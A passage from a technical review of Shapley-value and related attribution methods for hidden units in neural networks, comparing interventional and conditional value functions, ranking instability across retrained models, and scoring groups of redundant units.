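Shapley values also depend on the reference value. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that, with a reference of zero, a neuron whose activation is zero always has a Shapley value of zero, even if activating it would change the output a lot. Chen, Covert and colleagues give a similar example with two equivalent linear models that use a person's gender. For the same man, the feature scores 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1.

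As with ablation and IG, Shapley scores from different studies may not be comparable, because studies replace absent units with different values. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, replaced absent filters with their means, while Dixit and colleagues used zero.

Off-distribution states are a bigger problem for Shapley values than for single ablation, because many of the sets in the average leave out most of the network. In Inception-v3, nearly all of these sets produce a network that no longer works. One reply is that a filter adds almost nothing to a broken network, so these states have little effect on the ranking. Shah and colleagues accept that ablation pushes activations off-distribution, and claim only that their COAR scores predict the effects of ablation.

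Another option is to train the network to cope with missing units. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet while randomly dropping half of its filters at each step. The network still worked after almost half of its filters were removed, starting with the lowest-scoring, but removing the 30 highest-scoring filters ruined its performance. Its scores were also more concentrated around zero than the original network's. This kind of training changes the network being explained, so it can't show that the scores of an ordinarily trained network are reliable.

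## Interventional or conditional: how to fill in the units that are absent

A Shapley value depends on what the network outputs when some units are absent, and the axioms do not specify how to fill in those units. A researcher can draw their values from the data instead of picking a single reference value, but then has to decide whether the draw should depend on the values of the present units. In the four-unit network, D has no effect on the output, and it scores 0 if the draw does not depend on the present units (interventional) or 0.175 if it does (conditional).

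Researchers have argued about this choice since at least 2019, almost always as it applies to input features such as age or income. Hidden units differ from input features in ways that make some of these arguments stronger and others weaker.

### Two formulas and their many names

Let a be the units' activations on the input being explained, and a′ their activations on an input drawn at random from the data. S is the set of present units and R is the set of absent ones. The interventional value function is

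v(S) = E[ F(a_S, a′_R) ],

and the conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ F(a_S, a′_R) | a′_S = a_S ].

Both formulas hold the present units at their activations on the explained input and average the output F over values for the absent units. The interventional formula takes those values from all inputs in the data, while the conditional formula takes them only from inputs that give the present units those same activations.

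If the units are independent, the present ones give no information about the absent ones, so conditioning on them changes nothing and the formulas agree. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate this with the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, for an input where every feature is 1 and each feature's mean is zero. When the features are independent, both methods give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the interventional scores stay the same, but Rozenfeld's formula gives conditional scores of 2 + ρ/2 for x₂ and 3 − ρ/2 for x₃.

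The two methods can give the same scores even when units are correlated. For example, A and B are perfectly correlated, but each scores 0.25 under both methods because the network treats them identically.

The names are confusing, partly because different papers use different ones for the same method:

| Names in use | Where the absent units' values come from |
|---|---|
| Interventional, marginal, off-manifold, random baseline | The data, drawn together, ignoring the present units |
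| Conditional, observational, on-manifold | The data, given the present units |
| Joint-marginal, product of marginals | The data, each unit drawn separately |
| Baseline, single-reference | One fixed value per unit, such as zero |

Drawing each absent unit separately breaks even the correlations among them, so it produces less realistic inputs than the interventional method does. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts nevertheless rated this approach the clearest of the variants. Explanations that people find clear may therefore depend on very unrealistic inputs.

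"Marginal" and "conditional" have other meanings in statistics. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), marginal importance is how much a variable improves predictions when used alone, and conditional importance is how much it adds once all the others are known. A variable that merely correlates with the signal can have high marginal importance in this sense, but its marginal Shapley value is zero if the model does not use it.

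A paper may give the formula for conditional scores but report interventional ones because of how its software computes them. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP's scores are conditional by definition, but its algorithm assumes independent features and so estimates interventional scores. TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, offers more than one method, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases use the interventional one by default. Sarpong and Commey recommend that authors state the assumptions behind any scores they report.

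### The interventional case: what does the function do?

Janzing and colleagues argue that explaining a model means finding out how changing its inputs would change its output. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income and spending may share causes, but a programmer can enter a different income without changing the spending figure.

In the causal notation of Judea Pearl, this is an intervention, written do(a_S). It cuts the links between the features in S and all the others, but leaves the links among those others intact. The remaining features therefore keep their usual joint distribution, so

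E[ F | do(a_S) ] = E[ F(a_S, a′_R) ],

which is the interventional value function. Conditioning is different, because people with a high income also tend to spend more, so the average output for them reflects both features.

Interventional methods give no credit to a feature the model doesn't use, since changing it never changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi treat this as a requirement for any attribution method, and they found that conditional values violate it in practice. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but the conditional method also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such a score could lead someone to believe that a model uses a feature when it doesn't.

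They also found a problem with estimating conditional values directly from data. The simplest estimate averages the model's output over examples that match the explained one on the present features. If every measurement is unique, no other example matches on even one feature. The first feature added in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting near matches helps, but there is no obvious rule for how near they should be.

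Rozenfeld makes a more basic objection to the conditional method. With two correlated features, the conditional Shapley values equal the average of two causal analyses, one in which feature 1 causes feature 2 and one in which feature 2 causes feature 1. Neither analysis is right if the features merely share a cause. Rozenfeld therefore considers the conditional method fundamentally flawed, but sees the interventional method's reliance on unusual inputs as a practical problem that researchers can at least partly fix.

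Janzing and colleagues' experiments support interventional scores less than they seem to. In one, they repeatedly picked four measurements from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from its mean, and interventional scores came closer to it than conditional scores did. But that definition is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments show how far conditional scores depart from this standard without testing whether the standard is right.

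### The conditional case: where does the network operate?

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead ask what output to expect when only some of the features are known. The conditional expectation is the answer with the smallest average squared error. They warn that explanations assuming independence "might be very wrong" when features are strongly dependent, even for a linear model. They extend KernelSHAP to estimate the conditional distributions, for instance by assuming that the features are jointly Gaussian. Janzing and colleagues call this kind of improvement conceptually flawed.

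Interventional values also depend on the model's outputs for inputs it never encounters. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, use the example of a handwritten digit. The method keeps some of the image's pixels and fills in the rest from other images, which produces a jumble that doesn't look like any digit. Training does not constrain what a model does with such an image, so its output could be almost anything.

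One test of how much this matters used artificial data with a known answer. Each of the 10,000 examples had 20 features, normally all noisy copies of a single coin flip. In 1% of the examples, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite side of the coin. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly. Since the first five features make an example an outlier, they should have the five highest scores.

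Interventional explanations failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The detector detects broken correlations, and interventional values break correlations whenever they combine features from different examples. The explanation method therefore created many of the outliers that the detector responded to.

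Another experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The retrained network agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The two networks' conditional scores were similar.

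Both sides can cite this result. The new network apparently no longer responds to the entry for sex, so an interventional score of zero correctly describes the effect of changing that entry. But the network still treats men and women almost exactly as before, presumably through other features that correlate with sex. Someone looking for discrimination would need to know that, and the interventional score doesn't show it.

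Frye and colleagues also compared conditional Shapley values with how much each feature improves prediction. They used ten yes-or-no features about drug use to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features. Shapley values based on the accuracy of these models matched the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten features. When a model predicts well, its conditional values therefore measure how much information each feature carries about the answer.

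### Loan decisions and gene expression

Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is right in general, and that the choice should depend on the goal. They illustrate each goal with one experiment.

The first experiment was about people who are refused a loan and want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether an applicant would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional Shapley value and, separately, by conditional Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their mean values, starting at the top of each ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

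This experiment could not have favoured the conditional ranking. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its mean. The experiment illustrates well what interventional scores measure, but it assumes that applicants can change one feature and leave the rest alone, which they often can't.

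In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for the genes that affect a patient's response to a drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, but simulated the drug response by summing the measurements of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that gives most features a weight of zero. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include the gene that affects the response. Conditional values still give credit to the dropped genes, and at every cutoff the top of the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the top of the interventional ranking.

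An elastic net, another form of linear regression, spreads its weights over correlated features. Its interventional scores also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso's did, and it took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. This doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing neural network, because training another model to spread its weights would change what is being explained.

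Chen and colleagues call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, agree that the purpose of the explanation matters but dispute the labels, because conditional values depend on the model as well as the data. They give two examples of a model that uses only one of two correlated features. In court, the model uses whether a defendant has reoffended but not their race, and the defendant wants to know whether it uses race. In a hospital, the model uses a patient's heart rate but not whether they are obese. The patient may still want obesity to receive some credit, since losing weight could lower their heart rate.

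The hospital example depends on obesity causing a high heart rate. If the two merely had a common cause, losing weight would not help, but the conditional score would be the same. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that causal knowledge would be better, but they use conditional values because such knowledge is often unavailable.

### Three attempts to have both

Michiels and colleagues split each conditional score into two parts. Whenever a feature joins a set, they first calculate the effect of setting it while the absent features keep the distribution they had before. They then calculate the further effect of what the feature reveals about the absent ones. For the four-unit network with all neurons at 1, this gives:

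| Neuron | Effect of setting it | Effect of what it reveals | Conditional score | Interventional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| D | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 |

The split separates C from D, even though they have the same conditional score. However, the effect of setting C is only half of its interventional score. In the orders where D comes first, D's value already implies that C is 1, so setting C adds nothing. Ranking the neurons by the effects of setting them therefore puts A and B above C, which ranks first under interventional values.

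A more direct compromise is Taufiq and colleagues' ManifoldShap. It sets the present features by intervention, then discards combinations that fall outside a chosen region Z, such as the region where the data lie. If g is 1 inside this region and 0 outside it, the value function is

v(S) = E[ F(a_S, a′_R) × g(a_S, a′_R) ] / E[ g(a_S, a′_R) ].

Changes to the model outside Z cannot affect these scores. This blocks a known way of hiding discrimination, in which a model discriminates on real inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates. The method requires choosing Z and usually training a classifier to recognise it. The probability of landing inside Z once the present features are set must also be above zero, because the formula divides by it.

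In the four-unit network, D's score depends heavily on Z. If Z contains only combinations that occur in the data, setting D to 1 leaves only the cases in which C is also 1. D then scores 0.175, the same as under conditional values, even though the output doesn't depend on it. If D matched C on only 90% of inputs, all four combinations of C and D would sometimes occur. D would then score 0 if Z included all of them, but 0.175 if Z left out the mismatches as too rare. Its conditional score would be 0.14. For strongly correlated units, ManifoldShap can therefore give either the interventional or the conditional answer, depending on which combinations a researcher includes in Z.

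Kumar and colleagues discuss another proposal, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. An effect fully determined by its cause then gets no credit. This requires some knowledge of the causes, and the scores depend on how much of it the researcher supplies.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional values a "catch-22". Suppose a model has three features and the third is always the product of the other two. Interventional values fill in the third without regard to the other two, so they almost always test the model on impossible inputs. Conditional values avoid this, but need a separate distribution for each of the 2^d subsets of d features. Conditional values also depend on which features the researcher includes.

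For example, suppose the output is the product of two independent fair coin flips, P and Q, both equal to 1. Each has a conditional score of 0.375. If the researcher adds a copy of Q to the list, P's score rises to 0.417, while Q and its copy get 0.167 each. P's score is now two and a half times Q's, although neither the output nor the data has changed. It rises because P is now more often added after Q's value is known, and adding P raises the expected output more when Q is known to be 1. Under interventional values, a copy that does not affect the output scores zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. This matters in wide layers, where many neurons carry overlapping information and researchers may score only some of them.

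### Units in the same layer and in different layers

The distinction between true features and model inputs fits the units in a single layer well, though it can seem artificial when the feature is a person's income. Neurons in the same layer are correlated because they share upstream causes, the input and the earlier layers, but they do not feed into one another. So if an experimenter overwrites one neuron, the others keep their activations and only activations in later layers change.

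For units in one layer, the interventional formula therefore gives the actual average effect of setting the units in S. This extends an argument that Janzing and colleagues made only for inputs. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) comes close to this conclusion by treating a network as a structural causal model, in which each neuron's activation is a function of the activations of the neurons that feed it.

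Units in different layers are more complicated because an earlier unit can change a later one. Suppose neuron U feeds neuron V in the next layer, V always equals U, and the output is V. Both are 1 on the explained input, and each is 1 on half of the data, so U and V have 0.5 to share. Three reasonable rules give these scores:

| Rule | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Fix present neurons at 1 and overwrite absent ones with values from the data | 0 | 0.5 |
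| Fix present neurons at 1 and let absent ones respond | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overwrite absent neurons with values from the data and let present ones respond | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Applied to a flat list of U and V, the interventional formula fixes one and overwrites the other. U scores zero because the output is computed from V alone, even though U fully controls V. If absent neurons respond to their inputs instead, fixing either U or V is enough to make the output 1, so the two score equally. If present neurons respond, the scores are again equal, but because the output is certain to be 1 only when both are present. Ghorbani and Zou's method for convolutional filters lets the present units respond and overwrites absent filters with their means. "Interventional" therefore does not fully describe a Shapley value calculated across several layers.

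Causal information is easier to get for hidden units than for input features. Rozenfeld traces the problems of both methods to missing causal information, and Michiels and colleagues use conditional values partly because such information is hard to get. In a neural network, the code and weights specify exactly how each unit depends on the others, so a researcher can find the effect of setting any group of units by running the network instead of inferring it from correlations. This seems to be a strong reason to prefer interventions for questions about what hidden units cause, though the papers on input features do not discuss it.

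In experiments with coherent counterfactual ablation, Bleher lowers a neuron's activation by changing the network's input rather than overwriting the neuron, and records which other neurons change too. This method creates only combinations of activations that the network can produce. But it doesn't isolate the neuron, because changing the input can affect every other neuron, including those in earlier layers.

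One test network was a small, hand-built classifier that sorted points into four quadrants. The strongest links ran in both directions between the neuron for a quadrant and the two earlier neurons that detected the signs of the coordinates. Signals in this network travel only forwards, so overwriting the later neuron could not have changed the earlier ones. The backward links instead show that the neurons help represent the same feature. The method has only been tried on very small networks. Networks with random weights produced link structures about as large as those of trained ones, so a large structure is not evidence that the network learned it.

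### Editing a unit and reading a unit

Interventional scores are the natural choice for an engineer who wants to predict what will happen when they overwrite or remove a unit. The objection to off-distribution states is also much weaker here, because an edit that breaks the correlation between C and D puts the network in such a state, and the engineer needs to know what the network does there. From a conditional score, the engineer would expect changing D to matter as much as changing C, when changing D does nothing.

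The objection is stronger if the intervention is meant to show how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unusual state is harmful depends on the claim. For example, two activations can change in ways that cancel out when the next layer multiplies them by its weights. Claims about what the layer as a whole computes still hold because its result is the same, but a claim about one of those units could be wrong because each activation's contribution has changed.

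Unlike the engineer, a monitor (a program that reads a network's activations to predict or flag its behaviour) never sets a unit. For a monitor, units should therefore be ranked conditionally, by how much knowing each unit's activation changes the expected output. In the four-unit network, D's activation gives exactly as much information about the output as C's, but the interventional ranking puts D last. Someone who used that ranking to choose units for a monitor would discard a useful signal.

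The argument for this division between editing and reading is an analogy with the one between loans and genes. Chen and colleagues studied linear models of input features, and none of the work above compares interventional and conditional rankings of hidden units for both editing and reading.

Relying on conditional Shapley values alone to choose which units to monitor is also risky, because correlations can change. If D stops following C on new kinds of input, a monitor that reads D will fail, while one that reads C will still read a value that the output uses. The designer could have learned from the interventional score that D has no effect of its own.

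The highest-scoring units also may not be the best set to read. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain where X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise. X₁ adds no information once X₃ is known, but it still has a positive Shapley value because it helps in orders where it comes before both X₂ and X₃. Similarly, C and D have equal conditional scores, but a monitor that already reads C gains nothing from D.

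### Estimating conditional values for hidden units

No one seems to have published estimates of conditional Shapley values for the effect of hidden units on a network's own output. *HINT* (2022) comes closest, but it scores neurons by how much they help to identify a concept. For each sampled set of neurons, it keeps their activations, randomises the others, and retrains a classifier to detect the concept. The classifier can learn to use any correlation between the kept neurons and the concept.

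Frye and colleagues' experiment on drug use suggests that *HINT*'s score should resemble a conditional score, because retraining a model on each subset gave the same results there as conditional values. But *HINT* measures information about a concept, not about the network's output, so a neuron could score highly even if the rest of the network did not use it. That is acceptable for a monitor that detects the concept, but not for predicting the effect of an edit.

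Conditional values would be difficult to estimate for a whole layer. Activations are usually continuous, so exact matches between examples are rare, and the simplest estimate would tend to give every neuron the same score, as it did with the noisy diabetes data. Li and Janson also observed that the other neurons in a layer almost determine each neuron's activation. If a few dozen neurons are enough to predict the output, the first few dozen in each order will receive nearly all the credit. In a layer of thousands, most scores would then be small and close together, so conditional values would not by themselves make the ranking stable.

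One of Frye and colleagues' methods might still be practical. It trains a single model to predict the original model's output from random subsets of the features, which avoids estimating each conditional distribution separately. Applied to a hidden layer, it would predict the network's output from random subsets of activations. Taufiq and colleagues warn that such a model is even harder to train than the one it explains.

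Researchers have few ways to check estimates of conditional scores, even for tables of input features. The packages shapr and xplainfi can estimate these scores, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, neither provides confidence intervals with proven coverage. Without reliable intervals, it is hard to tell whether a small gap between two scores is real.

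## The case for reporting groups and ties instead of a full ranking

When all four neurons in the four-unit network are at 1, every method above gives A and B equal scores, but a full ranking still has to list one of them first. That order is arbitrary if the two units are interchangeable, because no fact about the network makes one more important than the other. A report should instead list them as tied or give the pair a single score.

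Swapping A and B leaves the output function, the data and the explained input unchanged, so a method that depends only on these must score them equally. If a ranking puts one above the other, the reason must be something else, such as sampling error or the order in which the software stores the neurons.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make a related argument about input features that are interchangeable in the data, even if each trained model favours one of them. They consider a model that someone retrains many times with different random seeds, and define three properties of a feature ranking:

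- **Faithful:** the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients.)

Suppose retraining can produce one model that scores unit j above unit k and another that scores k above j. A complete ranking must put one unit above the other. If it is also stable, it puts the same unit first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

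Caraker and colleagues verified this proof in the proof assistant Lean. They concede that the central step is almost trivial, since one fixed ranking can't match models that rank the features differently. The more substantial claim is that models with opposite rankings exist whenever two features play symmetric roles in the data. Take any model that scores j above k and swap the roles of the two features. The new model is just as accurate on average, but it scores k above j. If the training procedure doesn't favor either feature, both models are equally likely.

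Gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, shows how retraining can reverse a ranking. When two features are interchangeable, the one the first tree uses captures much of the signal they share, so the other gets a lower score. Each feature is equally likely to be used first, so two independently retrained models rank the pair in opposite orders half the time.

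Real data can come close to this limit. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of pairs of retrained models. But correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. Another pair in the same dataset, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable.

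Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

They describe 68% as a conservative estimate because 20 models detect a pair right at the threshold only 32% of the time. But a pair whose less common order appears in just 5% of models still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and one such crossing makes the whole dataset count as unstable. With hundreds of correlated pairs, some will probably cross by chance, so part of the 93% may be due to the number of pairs tested.

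### Averaging scores over retrained models

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models (at least 25 are recommended) and averages each feature's score across them. In one synthetic test, averaging over 25 models brought the flip rate for correlated features below 1%. In another, it lowered the rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

The two tumour measurements were harder to settle. Their order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50, but only 50 models were available, so every average of 50 was the same average. A better guide is the formula that Caraker and colleagues give for the number of models needed to get the flip rate down to 5%:

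M ≈ 2.71 σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the average gap between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. For the tumour measurements Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120.

If the features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them. The average gap shrinks as models are added, but it is still equally likely to favour either feature, so two independent averages disagree half the time. Averaging alone doesn't produce ties, so Caraker and colleagues add a test that declares a tie when the average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. A tie means that the features cannot be separated with the models trained so far, though they might be with a larger set.

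The benefit seems to come from training the models independently. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, found that changing only the seed largely removed the advantage of the feature chosen first, at least when the true relationship was linear.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the models' predictions and explaining the combined model, rather than averaging the models' explanations. The paper studies importance measures based on prediction error. Averaging these scores reduces random variation but does not remove the errors each model makes about the data, whereas the combined model makes smaller errors. This is good advice for a scientist who wants to know which proteins predict a disease. It is less useful for someone who has to explain one deployed model, because the combined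 model is a different model.

### When conditional values do not help

Conditional Shapley values, which use the data to predict absent features from the present ones, also produce these flips if the two features have equal causal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Caraker and colleagues prove this with the same swap as before. If the effects differ enough, the order can become stable.

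It is unclear how much the effects must differ before their order is stable, because two tables in the paper conflict. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and the other gives zero. The first implies that the effects must differ by about 0.9, while the second implies that a difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is enough. Caraker and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

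The experiments also used the shap package's "interventional" mode rather than true conditional values. Caraker and colleagues warn that this mode is an approximation based on background data and does not exactly implement causal or conditional SHAP. The results therefore provide little evidence about conditional values.

Even if the order of conditional values flips, the gap between them may be much smaller than the gap between interventional values. By Rozenfeld's formula for linear models, the conditional scores of C and D in the four-unit network differ by 0.35(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two units. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is 0.035, compared with 0.35 for interventional values. Someone who looks at the scores as well as the order would see a near-tie in a single model.

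### What carries over to hidden units

The impossibility theorem applies to comparisons between retrained models that share named features. "Income" means the same thing in every model, so we can ask whether its rank changes. A researcher studying one fixed network has only one model, so a ranking of its hidden units can be both faithful and complete. Caraker and colleagues make the same point about a single deployed model, whose ranking is reproducible until someone retrains the model.

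Averaging over seeds is also much harder for hidden units, because a neuron's position in its layer has no meaning across seeds. If a researcher averaged the scores at each position over many retrained networks, all the positions in the layer would converge on the same score. The neurons would tie even if they had nothing in common within any one network.

A useful average across networks trained from different seeds requires matching units by what they do, but only a few per cent of GPT-2's neurons have close counterparts in the other networks. Features learned by sparse autoencoders may be easier to match than neurons. Nandan and colleagues cite evidence that these features align across separately trained models, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space the features span is more reproducible than the individual features.

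The argument for ties still holds because it does not depend on retraining. A and B are interchangeable within one network, so no amount of data or computation would reveal which is more important.

Exact symmetry is probably rare in trained networks, and units that tie under one intervention will usually not tie under another. For example, the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied after the word "an" practically tie when removed one at a time, but not when each works alone. Anyone who reports a tie should therefore name the intervention.

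### Scoring a group as one unit

Even with ties reported, the members of a large redundant group can all rank low when the group is vital. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect for strongly dependent input features and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

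The simplest way to score a group is to add up its members' scores. Another is to treat each group as a single player and calculate Shapley values for the groups, which can give a different result. For example, suppose the output is 1 when units P, Q and R are all present and 0 otherwise, and P and Q form a group. Each unit's own Shapley value is 1/3, so the sum for the group is 2/3. If the group counts as one player, the group and R are equally necessary, so each scores 1/2.

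*Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) describes Owen values, which then divide the group's score among its members, giving P and Q 1/4 each. Treating groups as players also saves computation. With 20 groups, a researcher needs to evaluate about a million combinations, however many units each group contains.

In the four-unit network with all neurons at 1, most of the earlier disagreement disappears if A and B form one group and C and D another:

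| Method | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each neuron separately and adding the effects | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ablating the whole group | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Shapley values from zero | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Every method that treats A and B as one group ranks that group first. Interventional and conditional values also agree, as Miroshnikov and colleagues prove they must when the groups are independent of each other. Grouping also resolves the disagreement in the case where B is 0.5, in which integrated gradients ranked C first and Shapley values ranked A first. Both methods give A and B a joint score of 1.0.

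A group score hides how the members work together. Reporting the largest effect of removing any single member alongside the effect of removing the whole group would show whether one unit is enough or all are needed. These effects are 0 and 1.0 for A and B, but would be equal for a pair in which both units are needed.

### Partial orders

A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) build one in *Partial Order in Chaos* by collecting all the models that predict well enough and keeping only the comparisons that come out the same in every model.

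They illustrate the partial order with five neural networks trained on the same simulated data. Two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, had exactly symmetric roles in the true function, a third mattered less, and a fourth did nothing. Averaging the networks gave x₂ a score of 4.65 and x₁ a score of 3.90, falsely suggesting that x₂ matters more. Four of the five networks ranked x₂ higher, but the one that did not had the second-lowest error. The partial order puts both x₁ and x₂ above the third feature without ranking one above the other. It omits the fourth because the networks disagreed on the sign of its score.

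Requiring unanimity has an advantage over declaring ties with a statistical test, because unanimous comparisons are always consistent with each other. Suppose three features score 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, and a test can only detect gaps above 0.5. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third differ, so the ties don't form consistent groups. Laberge and colleagues also prove that every comparison in their partial order holds in the averaged ranking, so using the partial order only removes comparisons.

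The drawback is that a single model that disagrees with the rest can block a comparison, so the result depends on how much error the researcher tolerates. If the tolerance is too high, hardly any comparisons remain. Laberge and colleagues can check whether all models agree when the models are additive models, kernel ridge regressions or random forests. They can't do this for neural networks in general, so a researcher would have to rely on a sample of trained models.

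The same rule can apply across methods within a single network. In all five sets of scores for the four-unit network, A ties with B, and D never scores above another neuron. Conditional values rank A above C, but the other four sets rank C above A, so the order of those two is left undecided.

### Consensus over analysis settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies a similar idea to circuits in language models. It starts with an attribution graph, a map of how learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Researchers prune this graph to a manageable size with one threshold for features and another for the connections between them, and different thresholds produce different circuits.

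CIRCUS prunes the same graph under several settings and records how often each connection survives. Connections that survive every time form the core. Others that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. The settings must not be nested, because if each one kept everything that the next stricter one kept, the core would be the circuit from the strictest setting. Parekh avoids this by combining strict feature thresholds with loose connection thresholds and vice versa.

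Across nine such settings, the circuits for a given prompt had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B, so the circuit depended heavily on the threshold. The core was about 40 times smaller than all the circuits combined, but kept 81% of the total connection strength in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

To test whether the core matters causally, Parekh copied the activations of its features from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift over 20 prompts was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features, 1.6 for features matched on influence, and 34.2 for all the features in the combined circuits. Oddly, the matched features moved the output less than the random ones, which makes this control harder to interpret.

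Surviving more settings is only weak evidence that a connection has a larger effect. In an analysis with three settings, the Spearman correlation between a connection's survival rate and its estimated ablation effect was 0.29. The contingent connections carried 45% of the total influence, so discarding everything outside the core would lose much of it. Parekh stresses that the survival rates apply only to the chosen family of settings. The tests covered short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

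All the settings use the same graph, so they all inherit its errors. If the attribution method gave one of two redundant features all the credit, changing the thresholds would not reveal the other. A broader consensus could come from varying the method, the reference value or the examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that using different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

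However, a broader consensus can underrate redundant units because selections are divided among them. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) analyses this problem for the lasso. Across many data samples, the lasso selects each member of a correlated group only some of the time, so each can rank below a weaker feature that has no substitutes. Circuit searches such as ACDC, which kept one of two redundant heads depending on the search order, could have the same problem. If each head survived half of the runs, a core limited to heads kept in every run would contain neither, even though every run kept one of them. Counting how often at least one member of a group survives would avoid this, but only if the researcher already knows the groups.

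### Choosing the groups

Critics can object, with some justification, that grouping only moves the arbitrary choice from the order of the units to the boundaries of the groups. Units are usually grouped by correlation, which puts C together with D even though D does nothing, and can miss redundant units that are not correlated. The correlation threshold is another choice, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that wrong clusters lead to inaccurate estimates of stability.

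A claim about a group can be tested, whereas the order of two interchangeable units can't. If A and B are redundant, removing either one alone will have no effect, and removing both will lower the output by 1.0. Grouping C and D as redundant would fail this test because removing C alone changes the output.

Miroshnikov and colleagues showed that interventional and conditional group scores must match if the groups are independent, so comparing the two is another way to check a grouping. Suppose a researcher wrongly groups A with C and B with D. Interventional values give these groups 0.6 and 0.25, but conditional values give each group 0.425. The mismatch shows that the two groups share information.

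This check is necessary but not sufficient. A single group containing every unit always passes, and so does a grouping that separates two redundant units that vary independently. In wide layers, where the other neurons nearly determine each neuron's activation, any division into small groups will probably fail the check to some degree.

Miroshnikov and colleagues partly address this by building a tree of nested groups, from single features to broad clusters, using a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. Comparing scores at several levels of the tree would show whether a conclusion depends on how the researcher groups the features.

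Finding redundant groups directly takes a lot of computation. A researcher could remove units together and check whether the damage exceeds the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, but the 98,304 MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium form about 4.8 billion pairs. Testing pairs would also miss larger redundant groups.

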